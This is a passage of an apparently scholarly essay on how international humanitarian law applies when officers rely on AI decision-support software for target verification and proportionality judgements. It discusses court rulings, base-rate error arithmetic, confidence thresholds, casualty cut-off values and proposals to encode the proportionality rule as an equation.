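Critics can point out that no treaty mentions cognitive agency. Lewis and Sweeney concede that it is not a recognised legal term and that legal doctrine does not explicitly make it a condition of performing an obligation. They also note that "agency" may have no exact equivalent in many languages. A Russian translator, for example, would have to choose between phrases meaning a capacity for independent action, a capacity for making decisions and active legal capacity, depending on the context. Lewis and Sweeney reply that they are giving a standard account of the law in new words.

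That reply works better for some parts of the definition than for others. In its commentary, the ICRC reads the proportionality rule as requiring commanders to compare harm with advantage in good faith, which supports the "intentional" part for at least one important duty. The definition as a whole has less support. The government statements that Lewis and Sweeney collect mostly concern their other premise, that humans and not machines carry out the State's obligations. A Swiss legal officer came closer to addressing the definition in 2016, telling a meeting of experts that many pivotal rules of IHL "presume the application of evaluative decisions and value judgements". Lewis and Sweeney deduce the rest of the standard from how the legal framework is meant to function. The deduction is reasonable, but a State could reject it without contradicting any text.

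The standard does not specify how much officers may rely on software, as Lewis and Sweeney admit. A single limit for every duty would make little sense, but officers need to know the limit for the particular duty they are performing. The 2025 paper does not provide one even for the obligations it uses as examples.

Lewis and Wiheba go somewhat further by listing factors to consider, including how much influence the output is likely to have in practice, whether the user can understand and evaluate it, and what information is available about the tool's limits. The list also covers review and validation procedures, training and documentation. In one of their examples, an official may need to decide whether colleagues will treat an output as background information, as a presumptive recommendation or as an "operationally decisive" assessment. This distinction is useful because the same output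 calls for less scrutiny when it is one item in a file than when it normally settles the matter. A legal adviser can use the factors to decide what to investigate, but not to determine which combination of answers would make reliance unlawful.

It is also very difficult for outsiders to know what an officer was thinking. Adams and Clark, for example, leave the same entry in the log. Lewis's own earlier chapter strengthens this objection, because one of its conditions for respecting international law is that people outside the operation can find out what a State did and assess whether it was lawful. The chapter also describes a "double black box", in which armed forces use technology that is hard to understand and keep it secret. Parties to a conflict rarely reveal how their systems work and, at most, declare in general terms that they follow the rules.

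Courts infer states of mind from outward evidence in almost every criminal trial. An investigator could look at how long the officer had the file open, which sources the officer consulted, how often the unit rejected recommendations and what it was taught in training. Training and documentation are among the factors that Lewis and Wiheba list, and an armed force that wanted to show its compliance could keep such records. But it would also control them and might refuse to release them. The objection therefore bears more on enforcement than on whether the duty exists. A standard that outsiders can rarely verify may still guide an officer who wants to comply, although it will do little to restrain a State that does not.

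### What States might accept

Lewis and Sweeney leave it to States to say how much reliance each obligation allows. They ask governments to say whether the people responsible for a given obligation may use AI for any of its cognitive tasks and, if so, under what conditions those people can still exercise the required operation of mind.

They expect States to give a wide range of answers. A restrictive State might require humans to perform every cognitive task integral to an obligation without relying on AI, while a permissive one might allow extensive reliance, subject to conditions. Others might leave most tasks to humans, or reserve particular kinds of task for them. A State might also take different positions on different obligations, with stricter rules where an obligation requires a value judgement.

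Under the most restrictive position, Clark would fail to perform the duty. Baker probably would too, if she relied on images that software had selected for her. Few armed forces that use such software would want to accept that result, so they are unlikely to favor the restrictive position unless it covers only certain tasks. Under a permissive position, Clark could perform the duty if his program met the State's conditions. Adams fails under every position, because even extensive reliance must leave room for a conscientious and intentional operation of mind.

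The range excludes States that reject the framework altogether. A government that shared Jensen's results-only view would have no reason to ask what Adams was thinking. Lewis warned in his lecture that the deadlock in talks on autonomous weapons could spread to the wider discussion of military AI. He hoped to prevent this by offering criteria that States might be willing to endorse. Leaving the degree of reliance open makes the framework easier to endorse, but two governments could then accept it and still disagree about Clark.

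### Two rulings from civilian life

Two courts have had to decide what counts as the decision when a person acts on a computer's output. One case involved a loan and a European data-protection regulation, and the other a tax bill and a power under an Australian tax statute. Neither ruling governs military operations, but they are worth comparing because one court looked at the influence of a score and the other at what went on in an official's mind.

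The first comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to businesses such as banks. A woman the court calls OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

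Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The referring German court had found that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score in almost all cases. The credit agency SCHUFA had implied that its score was only preparation for the bank's decision. Under the ruling, SCHUFA may produce a score that plays this role only under one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that provides suitable safeguards.

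The judges worried that a narrower reading would let companies get around the rule. SCHUFA could have avoided the duty to explain its scoring because it did not decide on loans, while the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A similar gap can arise in targeting if the software's makers say the officer decides and the officer says the software had already identified the target.

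The ruling also suggests a way to deal with hidden states of mind. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks usually responded to a low score, so it did not ask what any bank employee had been thinking. An investigator could likewise ask how often officers in a unit depart from a program's recommendations. If they almost never do, the program may be making the decisions in practice, whatever its manual says. But officers may approve nearly everything either because they have stopped checking or because they check every case and the program is usually right. The European rule did not require the judges to distinguish between these explanations, but the standard of cognitive agency does require it.

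In the Australian case, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer named Celantano entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept $839,115.43, a figure described as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time, but in 2016 the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the letter had already settled the matter.

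All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as Pintarich understood it. But two held that the office had made no decision about the interest, because nobody there had reached a conclusion on his request. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to Australia's highest court failed, so the ruling stood.

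The majority's reasoning gives some support to the idea that an official act can look complete and still lack the thought that makes it a decision. The case also shows that judges can investigate that thought. The trial judge drew on Celantano's own note that the tax office would take payment "whilst we consider the remission" of interest, his mistaken belief that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and his later actions. Celantano's position differed from Adams's because he had reached a conclusion about a payment arrangement and the computer sent out something different. Adams intends to approve the strike he approves, so a court following the majority might well find that he had made a decision, though a poor one.

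Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several Australian government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He also thought that letting officials disown what they had sent out by saying they had meant something else would undermine basic principles of administrative law. The tax office benefited from its own officer's failure to read a letter, and the man who had trusted that letter lost the case.

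This would be disturbing in war, because a State might try to disown a strike by arguing that its officer had not really thought about it. Cognitive agency does not have this result if we treat the act and the duty separately. Adams used the State's authority to order the attack, so the attack can count as the State's even though his approval does not fulfil the duty to verify the target.

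## Verifying a target with the help of software

The duty that Adams failed to perform, to do everything feasible to verify the target, is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. The attacker must check that the target is military, that it does not have special protection, as a hospital would, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, stresses that this is not an obligation of result, so a commander who checks properly and still strikes the wrong building has not necessarily broken the rule. Bombing on mere suspicion does break it, and on this reading it does so even if the target turns out to be lawful.

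The rule requires an army to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, but Quéguiner sees no duty to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. An army with a drone overhead should therefore look at its images, while one without drones may have to rely on binoculars and informants.

### How much checking is feasible

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military concerns. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) treats this as weighing the civilians a check would save against the time and staff it would take, the risk to the attacker's troops, and the real targets that would escape. A State can therefore argue that a particular way of checking is too burdensome, whereas most rules of war, such as the ban on attacking civilian homes, allow no such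 weighing.

Suppose an army can halve the number of civilians on a list of 1,000 supposed fighters by delaying the use of a program to work on it further. The delay takes 100 civilians off the list if 200 of the names are wrong, but only five if ten are wrong. Wolf uses the same error rates, two in ten and one in 100, to show that the law may require a measure for a poor system but not for a good one.

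This gives a lawyer a method but no set rate for weighing civilian lives against hours of delay. Wolf says the balance need not follow the standard used in the proportionality rule, but he does not supply another. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, suggests that armed forces could use numbers. For instance, they might treat a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and also clashed starkly with military constraints. The second condition matters more. A phone call with a one-in-ten chance of revealing a family in the building takes little time or effort, so an officer who skipped it could hardly call it impracticable.

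Lack of time can justify a shorter check. When the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023, it said that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. That is reasonable if a rocket launcher will be gone in five minutes. Lack of time is a weaker excuse if the army's own software produces recommendations faster than its officers can read them, because the army could add reviewers or slow the software down.

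### The rule on doubt

The Protocol's rule that doubtful cases count as civilian is narrower for objects than for people. Article 50(1) covers any person, but Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and only when the doubt is about whether someone is using them for military action. It does not cover communications facilities or means of transport.

States differ on how much doubt triggers the rule. The United Kingdom applies it only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who describe these positions in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), think the rule on persons requires only that soldiers act honestly on the available information and not on speculation. The rule's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make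 it easier for soldiers to understand.

Quéguiner is stricter. He writes that an attacker in doubt must obtain more information first, and that an attack on a specific individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) describes a standard that seems to fall between these positions, under which rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target is legitimate.

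The United States long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual reversed this position and requires decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts objected that this goes further than the Protocol, because the presumption no longer depends on doubt, and they regard its place in customary law as unsettled. Under the American wording, a software recommendation has to give an officer information that overcomes the presumption, and a label alone provides very little.

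### From a class of targets to a person at an address

Wolf divides verification with software into stages and argues that the duty applies at each one, because an error at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian.

The first stage is legal qualification, in which people decide whom or what they may lawfully attack. They apply the law to the facts about a person, an object or a whole group, and reach a finding such as "members of this group's armed wing are lawful targets". If they wrongly include the group's civilian tax clerks, later steps may identify those clerks as targets even when each step works correctly. To check the finding, someone has to compare the definition of the target class with the rules on military objectives and with evidence of what its members do. Wolf found few signs that States intend to use software for legal qualification, so the ordinary precautions apply.

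Classification sorts individual people or objects into targets and non-targets. For example, software takes data about each resident of a district and gives each one a label or score. Some software looks for the fact that makes a target lawful, such as that a person is carrying munitions for an armed group. Other software relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is an excellent proxy in a war between regular armies. When fighters mix with civilians, there are only weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, and software has to combine many of them. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter. With nine signs the probability might be 80 per cent, and a single sign that the person is not a fighter could reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

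A civilian can show such signs for innocent reasons. People who have lost their homes, for example, often change address. The program can also malfunction or rely on a false sign from its training data. If nearly all the fighters in those data belonged to one ethnic group, the program may treat ethnicity as evidence and flag civilians from that group elsewhere.

The duty therefore requires the armed force, before anyone reviews a name, to choose between human and software-assisted classification, find out how often the chosen signs mislead, and decide how close a match to require. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of people who fully match the profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters fully match it. Accepting a 90 per cent match would include more fighters but also more civilians. An officer who sees that a person is "above threshold" is relying on someone else's earlier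 decision about how many civilians to put at risk.

A human then confirms or rejects each classification. The reviewer can judge whether the result seems right from the same data, or can test it against evidence the software has not used. New evidence helps only if it distinguishes fighters from civilians. According to a disputed press report, operators of the Israeli system Lavender checked only that the person was male, which cannot reveal that the program flagged a man by mistake.

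Identification and location connect a name on the list with a person in a particular place. Software combines the list with live data, such as phone signals or camera images, and produces a claim that this person is now at this address. But someone else may be carrying the phone, the face in the image may belong to another man, or the person may have left. American forces in Iraq in 2003 relied on satellite phone intercepts to locate enemy leaders, and Quéguiner points out that finding a phone does not necessarily mean finding its owner. Buildings can be misidentified too. NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building.

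Verifying a target means confirming its identity with a second source and taking a fresh look at the location, and repeating both checks if time passes before the strike. Andersin (2025) concludes that facial recognition can make identification more accurate, though its effectiveness depends on the operational environment.

A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform has to classify him as a fighter but does not need to know his name. When software picks people out of records, they must be both classified and identified, and the errors from the two steps accumulate. If 80 of every 100 names on a list belong to fighters and the tracking program finds the right person 95 times in 100, only 76 of every 100 alerts lead to a fighter on the list.

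### How an accurate program can be wrong about half the people it flags

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians. It classifies 97,840 people correctly, or 97.8 per cent of the adults, but most of the people it flags are civilians (1,960 of 3,760).

| Invented example | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
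|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the program | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Still listed after rubber-stamping | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Still listed after independent review | 1,710 | 392 | 81% |

The reason is the base rate, the proportion of fighters in the population before the program looks at anyone. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. The calculation multiplies each group's share of the population by the rate at which the program flags it:

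(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.018 ÷ 0.0376 ≈ 0.48

The overall accuracy of 97.8 per cent is nearly useless for this purpose, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent of the adults.

The share of flagged people who are fighters also depends on how many fighters live in the district. If the army moved the same program to a district where only 500 of 100,000 adults were fighters, and its two error rates stayed the same, it would flag 450 fighters and 1,990 civilians, so only 18 per cent of the people on the list would be fighters.

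The phrase "rate of false positives" can mislead. It may mean the share of civilians whom the program flags, which is 2 per cent here, or the share of flagged people who are civilians, which is 52 per cent. Wolf uses the phrase in both senses. A commander who hears "2 per cent" and takes it to be the share of civilians on the list of flagged people underestimates that share by a factor of 26.

In the last row of the table, a reviewer with independent evidence rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and 5 per cent of the true ones. This removes 1,568 civilians from the list, but also 90 fighters. Baker tries to do this kind of review by questioning the analyst and examining the images herself, while Adams leaves the software's list unchanged.

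Most real reviewers would probably fall between the two. Suppose one looks only at the data the program used, finds most of its reasoning plausible, and rejects just 20 per cent of the false flags and the same 5 per cent of true ones. The share of fighters on the list rises from 48 to about 52 per cent. The unit can truthfully report that a human examined every name, although nearly half of the people left on its list are civilians.

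Even the good review leaves 392 civilians on the list, almost one in five of the people on it. A second reviewer with further independent evidence and the same success rates would raise the share of fighters to about 95 per cent, sparing some 314 more civilians but missing about 86 more fighters. Whether the second review is feasible depends on how long it takes, how many analysts the army has and what those 86 fighters could do. On Wolf's approach, an army that could add the review with modest extra time, staff and risk would have great difficulty explaining why it did not.

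### What a confidence score can establish

The officer's screen showed a score of 87 per cent. Depending on the program's design, this may be an estimated probability that the building is a weapons store, or it may only measure how closely the building resembles earlier examples. Even a probability is reliable only if the makers have compared such scores with what people later found on the ground. A well-tested score of 87 per cent would mean that about 13 of every 100 buildings with that score were not weapons stores.

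Even a well-tested score resolves only part of the legal question. It does not reflect evidence the program never received, such as a neighbour's report that the fighters have left the building. The officer has to consider that evidence because the rule on doubt applies to the individual building, regardless of the average for similar buildings.

Vestner is more favourable to using numbers. He argues that doubt is closely linked to uncertainty and that armed forces can easily quantify it. They would set a threshold, perhaps 80 per cent certainty that a presumed civilian is not a civilian, and treat anything lower as doubt. The threshold could vary with the situation, but it should never be below 50 per cent, since uncertainty would then exceed certainty.

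Setting a threshold forces an army to decide in advance how much error it will accept. Without one, two officers may treat the same score differently, and nobody can tell which of them is following policy. But Vestner's minimum is very low. The careless review that raised the share of fighters to 52 per cent would meet it. At his example of 80 per cent, an army that attacked everyone just over that threshold would be attacking one civilian for every four fighters. The Protocol does not expressly accept or reject that ratio, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that soldiers must treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians.

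The army can therefore use a threshold to decide which cases to send to a human and which to drop at once, but a score above the threshold does not by itself show that no doubt remains. If the imagery contradicts a score of 95 per cent, the officer has a reason for doubt and must resolve that doubt before attacking.

### What a commander must know before relying on a system

Commanders have always had to judge whether their sources are reliable. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a United Nations war crimes prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Natali Gbele argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that commanders must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as the intelligence it processes, and that having a human decide does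 not satisfy the duty if an opaque or insufficiently validated program has shaped what that human sees.

Her argument follows from the stages. A commander who does not know how often the program errs cannot say whether another check is feasible, because nobody can estimate what that check would save. Wolf accordingly treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution in choosing the signs on which a program relies. This does not require the commander to understand the program's mathematics. It does require answers to some plain questions:

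- What does the label mean, and does the program detect the legally important fact or a proxy for it?
- What share of the people or buildings it flags are lawful targets in this district, at this threshold?
- Where and when did the army test it, and what has changed since?
- How old are the data behind a recommendation, and which of them can a reviewer check against an independent source?
- How many of the program's mistakes do the reviewers catch in the time they have?

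An armed force can estimate the answer to the last question by putting cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. The second question is harder to answer because testers need to establish who was a fighter. If they grade the program against the force's earlier suspicions, the test only measures how well the program reproduces those suspicions. Clark's evidence that the program made fewer mistakes than experienced analysts has the same weakness unless someone confirmed the answers independently.

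Old data need separate attention because a program can process an outdated entry quickly and without malfunctioning. Gbele illustrates this with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. She adds that if journalists could recognise the school from public sources, a similar check by the military appears to have been feasible.

Individual commanders cannot do all this testing themselves, and the law does not expect them to. Specialists can run the tests and report the results in a form an officer can use. But there is no common measure of adequate testing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was still urging governments to develop common good practices for it. A commander may therefore receive a validation certificate that has little bearing on the present operation, and would have to ask what the testers did.

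### Whether the law can require the use of AI

If software verifies some targets better than people do, a commander may have to use it. Lewis and Sweeney mention this possibility, and the wording of the duty gives it considerable support. The duty to do "everything feasible" does not exempt new tools, and Quéguiner's standard of the most effective means reasonably available could cover a program as easily as a drone. Wolf regards the choice between human and AI-assisted classification as itself a precaution, and finds no intrinsic reason why the assisted method must flag more civilians.

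Suppose an army already has a program that costs little to run, works in the conditions of the present operation and, together with its reviewers, mistakes fewer civilians for fighters than analysts working alone. Failing to use it would be difficult to defend, as would ignoring available drone images.

The argument does not create a duty to buy the program, because the rule covers only means that are reasonably available. The comparison also has to include the people who review the program's output. A program that beats analysts in a laboratory may make the whole process worse if reviewers stop looking for errors once they have it, so the army has to test the program and its reviewers together, as it will use them.

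Software that lowers the error rate can still put more civilians on the target list if it also speeds up the process. Suppose analysts without software produce 100 targets in a month, ten of them civilians, while analysts with software produce 1,000, 50 of them civilians. The error rate has halved, but five times as many civilians are on the list. The duty to verify each target favours using the software, but the commander must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. The case for compulsory use is therefore much stronger when the army uses the software to check targets it would attack anyway than when it uses it to find more.

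A duty to consult a program would also not require an officer to follow it. If a program designed to detect civilians raises a false alarm, the army loses time or perhaps a target, but if a program wrongly labels a home as a weapons store, the people inside may die. The argument for a duty to consult is therefore most persuasive for software that can give an officer a reason to hold fire. If Baker's images seem to show a weapons store but a detection program marks several people in the courtyard, she has to look again. If it marks nobody, she still has to consider whether there are people inside whom its sensors could not detect.

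## Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive

Suppose Baker confirms that a target is lawful but learns that civilians will probably die if she approves the strike. She must then decide, under the proportionality rule, whether those deaths would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage she anticipates. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Lewis and Sweeney cite, a "concrete and direct" advantage must be substantial and relatively close. A hope that repeated strikes will wear down enemy morale by next year would not count.

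Investigators and judges assess decisions about excessive civilian harm by the reasonable commander standard. A well-known version comes from the 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general convicted over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

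Broude and Levy (2019) stress in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators may consider only the information available at the time of the decision. But the judges' test applies the standard of a well-informed, sensible person, so ignoring a report or sincerely believing something absurd does not help a commander.

Reasonable use of information from software presumably includes accounting for the software's known errors. If earlier strikes killed twice as many people as a program predicted, a commander should not take its next estimate at face value. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Lewis and Sweeney cite, argue that armed forces must assess proportionality in light of their past performance.

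### Facts, forecasts and values

Lewis and Sweeney divide the duty into eight cognitive tasks. Most involve gathering facts, predicting effects or weighing one thing against another, though Lewis and Sweeney do not group them.

| Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Gather information about civilians in the area | Facts |
| Gather information about civilian objects | Facts |
| Gather information about the military advantage and assess it | Facts, prediction and valuing |
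| Consider whether the information is good enough | Facts, with a judgement about how much is enough |
| Work out the expected civilian harm | Prediction |
| Judge what amount of harm would be excessive | Valuing |
| Compare the expected harm with the advantage in the light of that judgement | Valuing |
| Refrain from any attack that may be excessive | Acting on the result |

Software can do much of the first kind of work, subject to the errors that affect verification. It also makes some predictions well. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, calls estimating collateral damage "physics, not ethics", because it mainly involves predicting what an explosion will do to its surroundings.

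That is true of the blast but not of the whole estimate, because someone has to decide which consequences the program should count. If a strike on a bridge also cuts off a city's electricity, people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając would count those deaths, but some lawyers disagree. The rule also covers injuries and damage to homes, which a forecast of deaths leaves out.

A single figure can also hide uncertainty. An estimate of four deaths may mean that four people are almost certain to die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 40. According to Chapa, engineers can reduce the uncertainty that AI brings to these judgements by improving the algorithm, and armed forces can reduce it by teaching commanders enough about the technology to recognise when it is likely to fail.

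### Four deaths and two days

Imagine that two officers, Baker and Clark, receive a program's forecast that a strike on an enemy command post would kill four civilians and put the post out of action for two days. The post directs artillery fire at a bridge that army engineers are repairing. Both officers accept the forecast. They also agree that a two-day pause in the shelling would let the engineers finish the bridge and would probably save a few soldiers, and that the shelling would then resume.

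Clark thinks destroying the bridge justifies the four civilian deaths. Baker thinks four deaths are too many for a two-day interruption. Neither has miscalculated or overlooked a fact. The program's figures are compatible with both views, and a more accurate forecast would not settle the matter, because Clark and Baker disagree about how many civilian deaths the interruption justifies.

Real cases can be just as hard. Zając recounts one from the legal scholar Gary Solis, in which an American captain was under fire with two wounded men. He tried to get the occupants out of a building he knew held a mother and a child, then fired missiles at it, killing both mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must give roughly equal weight to the lives of its soldiers and those of enemy civilians. On that view, the captain could accept two civilian deaths, but not six, to save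 his two men.

The law must also cover cases where the answer is unclear. Zając reads it as permitting an attack unless the harm significantly outweighs the advantage, which would probably let Clark go ahead. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that, ethically, soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate, which would support Baker. Programmers would have to choose between these positions before their software could classify the forecast harm as excessive or not.

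Now suppose that headquarters has set a limit of five civilian deaths for a strike on any command post. The program compares the forecast of four deaths with the limit and shows that the strike is within it. If the limit were three, the same data would put the strike over it. Someone at headquarters still made the value judgement, but made it earlier, for every command post at once, and perhaps without knowing about the bridge. If the army carries out 30 such strikes, each with a forecast of four deaths, all will be within the limit and the expected total will be 120 deaths, although nobody may have weighed any of those deaths against the military advantage of a particular strike.

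### From village scores to casualty limits

Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a long trend toward turning legal and ethical judgements into numbers. During the Vietnam War, American forces measured their progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective reports and manipulated data made the scores unreliable. The underlying mistake was to treat whatever they could not measure as unimportant, which critics later called the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time.

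In the same era the US military began to develop methods for estimating collateral damage, at first mainly to infrastructure and later in civilian deaths. After 2001 it added software tools and reference tables of how many people were likely to be in an area. One of the tools, nicknamed "Bugsplat", used imagery and other data to estimate harm around a target. Such models often left out secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of losing essential services.

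These estimates made it possible to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths that a commander could accept without asking a superior. Some American limits were zero, and others were reportedly 30. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, explains that the values determined when commanders had to refer a decision to a superior, not how much harm was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018, but press reports describe similar thresholds in Gaza.

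Dorsey argues that such numbers change how commanders reason, partly through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. An officer who starts from a limit of 30 may regard 12 expected deaths as few, whatever the target's military value. AI could strengthen this effect by producing more estimates faster and making them look more precise and objective than they are. Dorsey also fears that commanders who regularly follow a system's output will lose practice in making the assessment themselves.

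She is also concerned about the order of the legal steps. In her view, proportionality is a last safeguard for harm that remains after the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. An officer who sees "four, limit five" may never ask whether a strike at night would kill nobody. Failing to ask would breach the duty to take precautions, even if four deaths were not excessive.

Dorsey makes a good case that this danger exists, but she does not measure it. Her evidence is mostly historical, with some findings from other fields, such as a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI. The Vietnam scores show that bad data can mislead an army, but not that a sound estimate distorts a commander's judgement. Numbers can also restrain commanders. Under a limit of zero, they had to seek approval for any expected civilian death, and a commander without an estimate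 might give civilians less thought.

### Recommending a verdict or supplying intelligence

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, distinguishes systems that recommend a verdict, for instance that a strike would be proportionate, from systems that supply information a commander uses to reach one, such as the number of civilians in a district. She objects to both, but more strongly to the first kind, which she considers unfit for the purpose.

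Her first reason is that the law requires a judgement on the particular case, whereas a machine-learning system assesses each case by its resemblance to its training data. Second, civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit that a statistical method could use. Third, the decision involves placing a value on human life, which she thinks software cannot do because it has no life of its own to lose.

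The first reason has become weaker since Woodcock wrote in 2023. Current language models can process a file on a single strike and generate reasons that refer to its details. Human commanders also rely on past cases, and Dorsey recommends training them by comparison with earlier strikes. The second reason applies to people too, since Baker has no common unit either. But Baker makes the value judgement with the State's authority and has to answer for it. Woodcock therefore gives good grounds for saying that a program's verdict cannot replace the commander's, but weaker grounds for saying that a commander who has already reached a view must not use the program to look for something they missed.

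She objects to systems that only supply information because they can steer the commander's reasoning without appearing to. They may be unreliable in conditions that differ from their training data, reproduce bias in those data, or give results that nobody can explain. If a program classifies men of a certain age as fighters because past analysts did so, it removes them from the count of civilians, and the commander then makes a sincere judgement based on a number that is too low.

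Woodcock leaves room for commanders to use these systems but asks that they understand broadly how a system works, receive an explanation of the particular output and be able to justify how they used it. This standard is demanding when a program draws on thousands of sources, but it is hard to see how a commander could otherwise decide how much weight to give an estimate.

### Writing the rule as an equation

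Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, set out in 2022 to show that engineers could build the legal tests for an attack into one system. They express the proportionality rule as a division:

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p

The system first lists the possible attacks and predicts the outcomes of each, with their probabilities. It then scores those outcomes for harm and advantage and calculates the expected scores. Separate tests check proportionality, the duty to minimise harm, the choice between similar targets, any relevant treaties and the commander's goals. Under the proportionality test, an attack is lawful if the result does not exceed p, the point at which harm becomes excessive. The system ranks the attacks that pass these tests by military advantage.

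Human annotators would rate many possible outcomes, for example by how far they serve military advantage or protect civilian life, and a program would learn from these ratings to score new cases. Suppose it gives the four deaths a harm score of 40 and the two-day loss of the command post an advantage score of 50. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.8, so the strike is lawful if p is 1. If the annotators had valued such interruptions less, the advantage score might be 30. The ratio would then be about 1.33, and the same strike would be unlawful. If p were 0.5, the strike would be unlawful in both cases.

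The disagreement between Baker and Clark therefore arises in three parts of the equation: the harm score, the advantage score and p. Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit so that people can check them, but would let opaque neural networks produce the scores. An investigator could then confirm that 0.8 is less than 1 without learning why the network gave the command post a score of 50.

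The designers' test for minimising harm can also select the more harmful attack, because it chooses the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one attack scores 9 for harm and 100 for advantage, and another scores 1 and 10. The ratios are 0.09 and 0.10, so the test selects the first attack, which has nine times the harm. Article 57 contains no such preference for larger attacks. The designers could correct this by comparing only different ways of achieving the same objective.

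The 2022 proposal is a position paper without technical verification, and it does not claim that engineers could build each part in practice. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), a later paper from this line of research, is also a position paper. The 2022 proposal does show how the legal tests fit together and what information each one needs, which could help designers of more modest tools. It remains unproven whether a learned score captures what the law means by military advantage.

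### Whether human inconsistency favours software

A better argument for automation starts from how inconsistently people judge civilian harm. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested these judgements in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers and 960 lay US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts did not agree among themselves on a number, and neither did the officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

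A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Whether a family survives may then depend on who is on duty to make the judgment. A program could at least apply the same standard to everyone.

The experts and officers in the 2020 study, unlike the laypeople, did however respond well to changes in the relevant facts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, reports a separate experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings. Their judgements also responded to the facts that ought to matter. The disagreement may therefore lie largely in where people draw the line, as it does between Baker and Clark.

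Software would not remove that kind of disagreement. A system trained on ratings by American officers would probably permit more civilian deaths than one trained on ratings by Israeli officers, even though each would be consistent. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, argues that the law is deliberately flexible rather than consistent, because reasonable commanders often weigh the same facts differently. That flexibility has drawbacks for civilians, but inconsistency among people does not show that any one program has the right answer.

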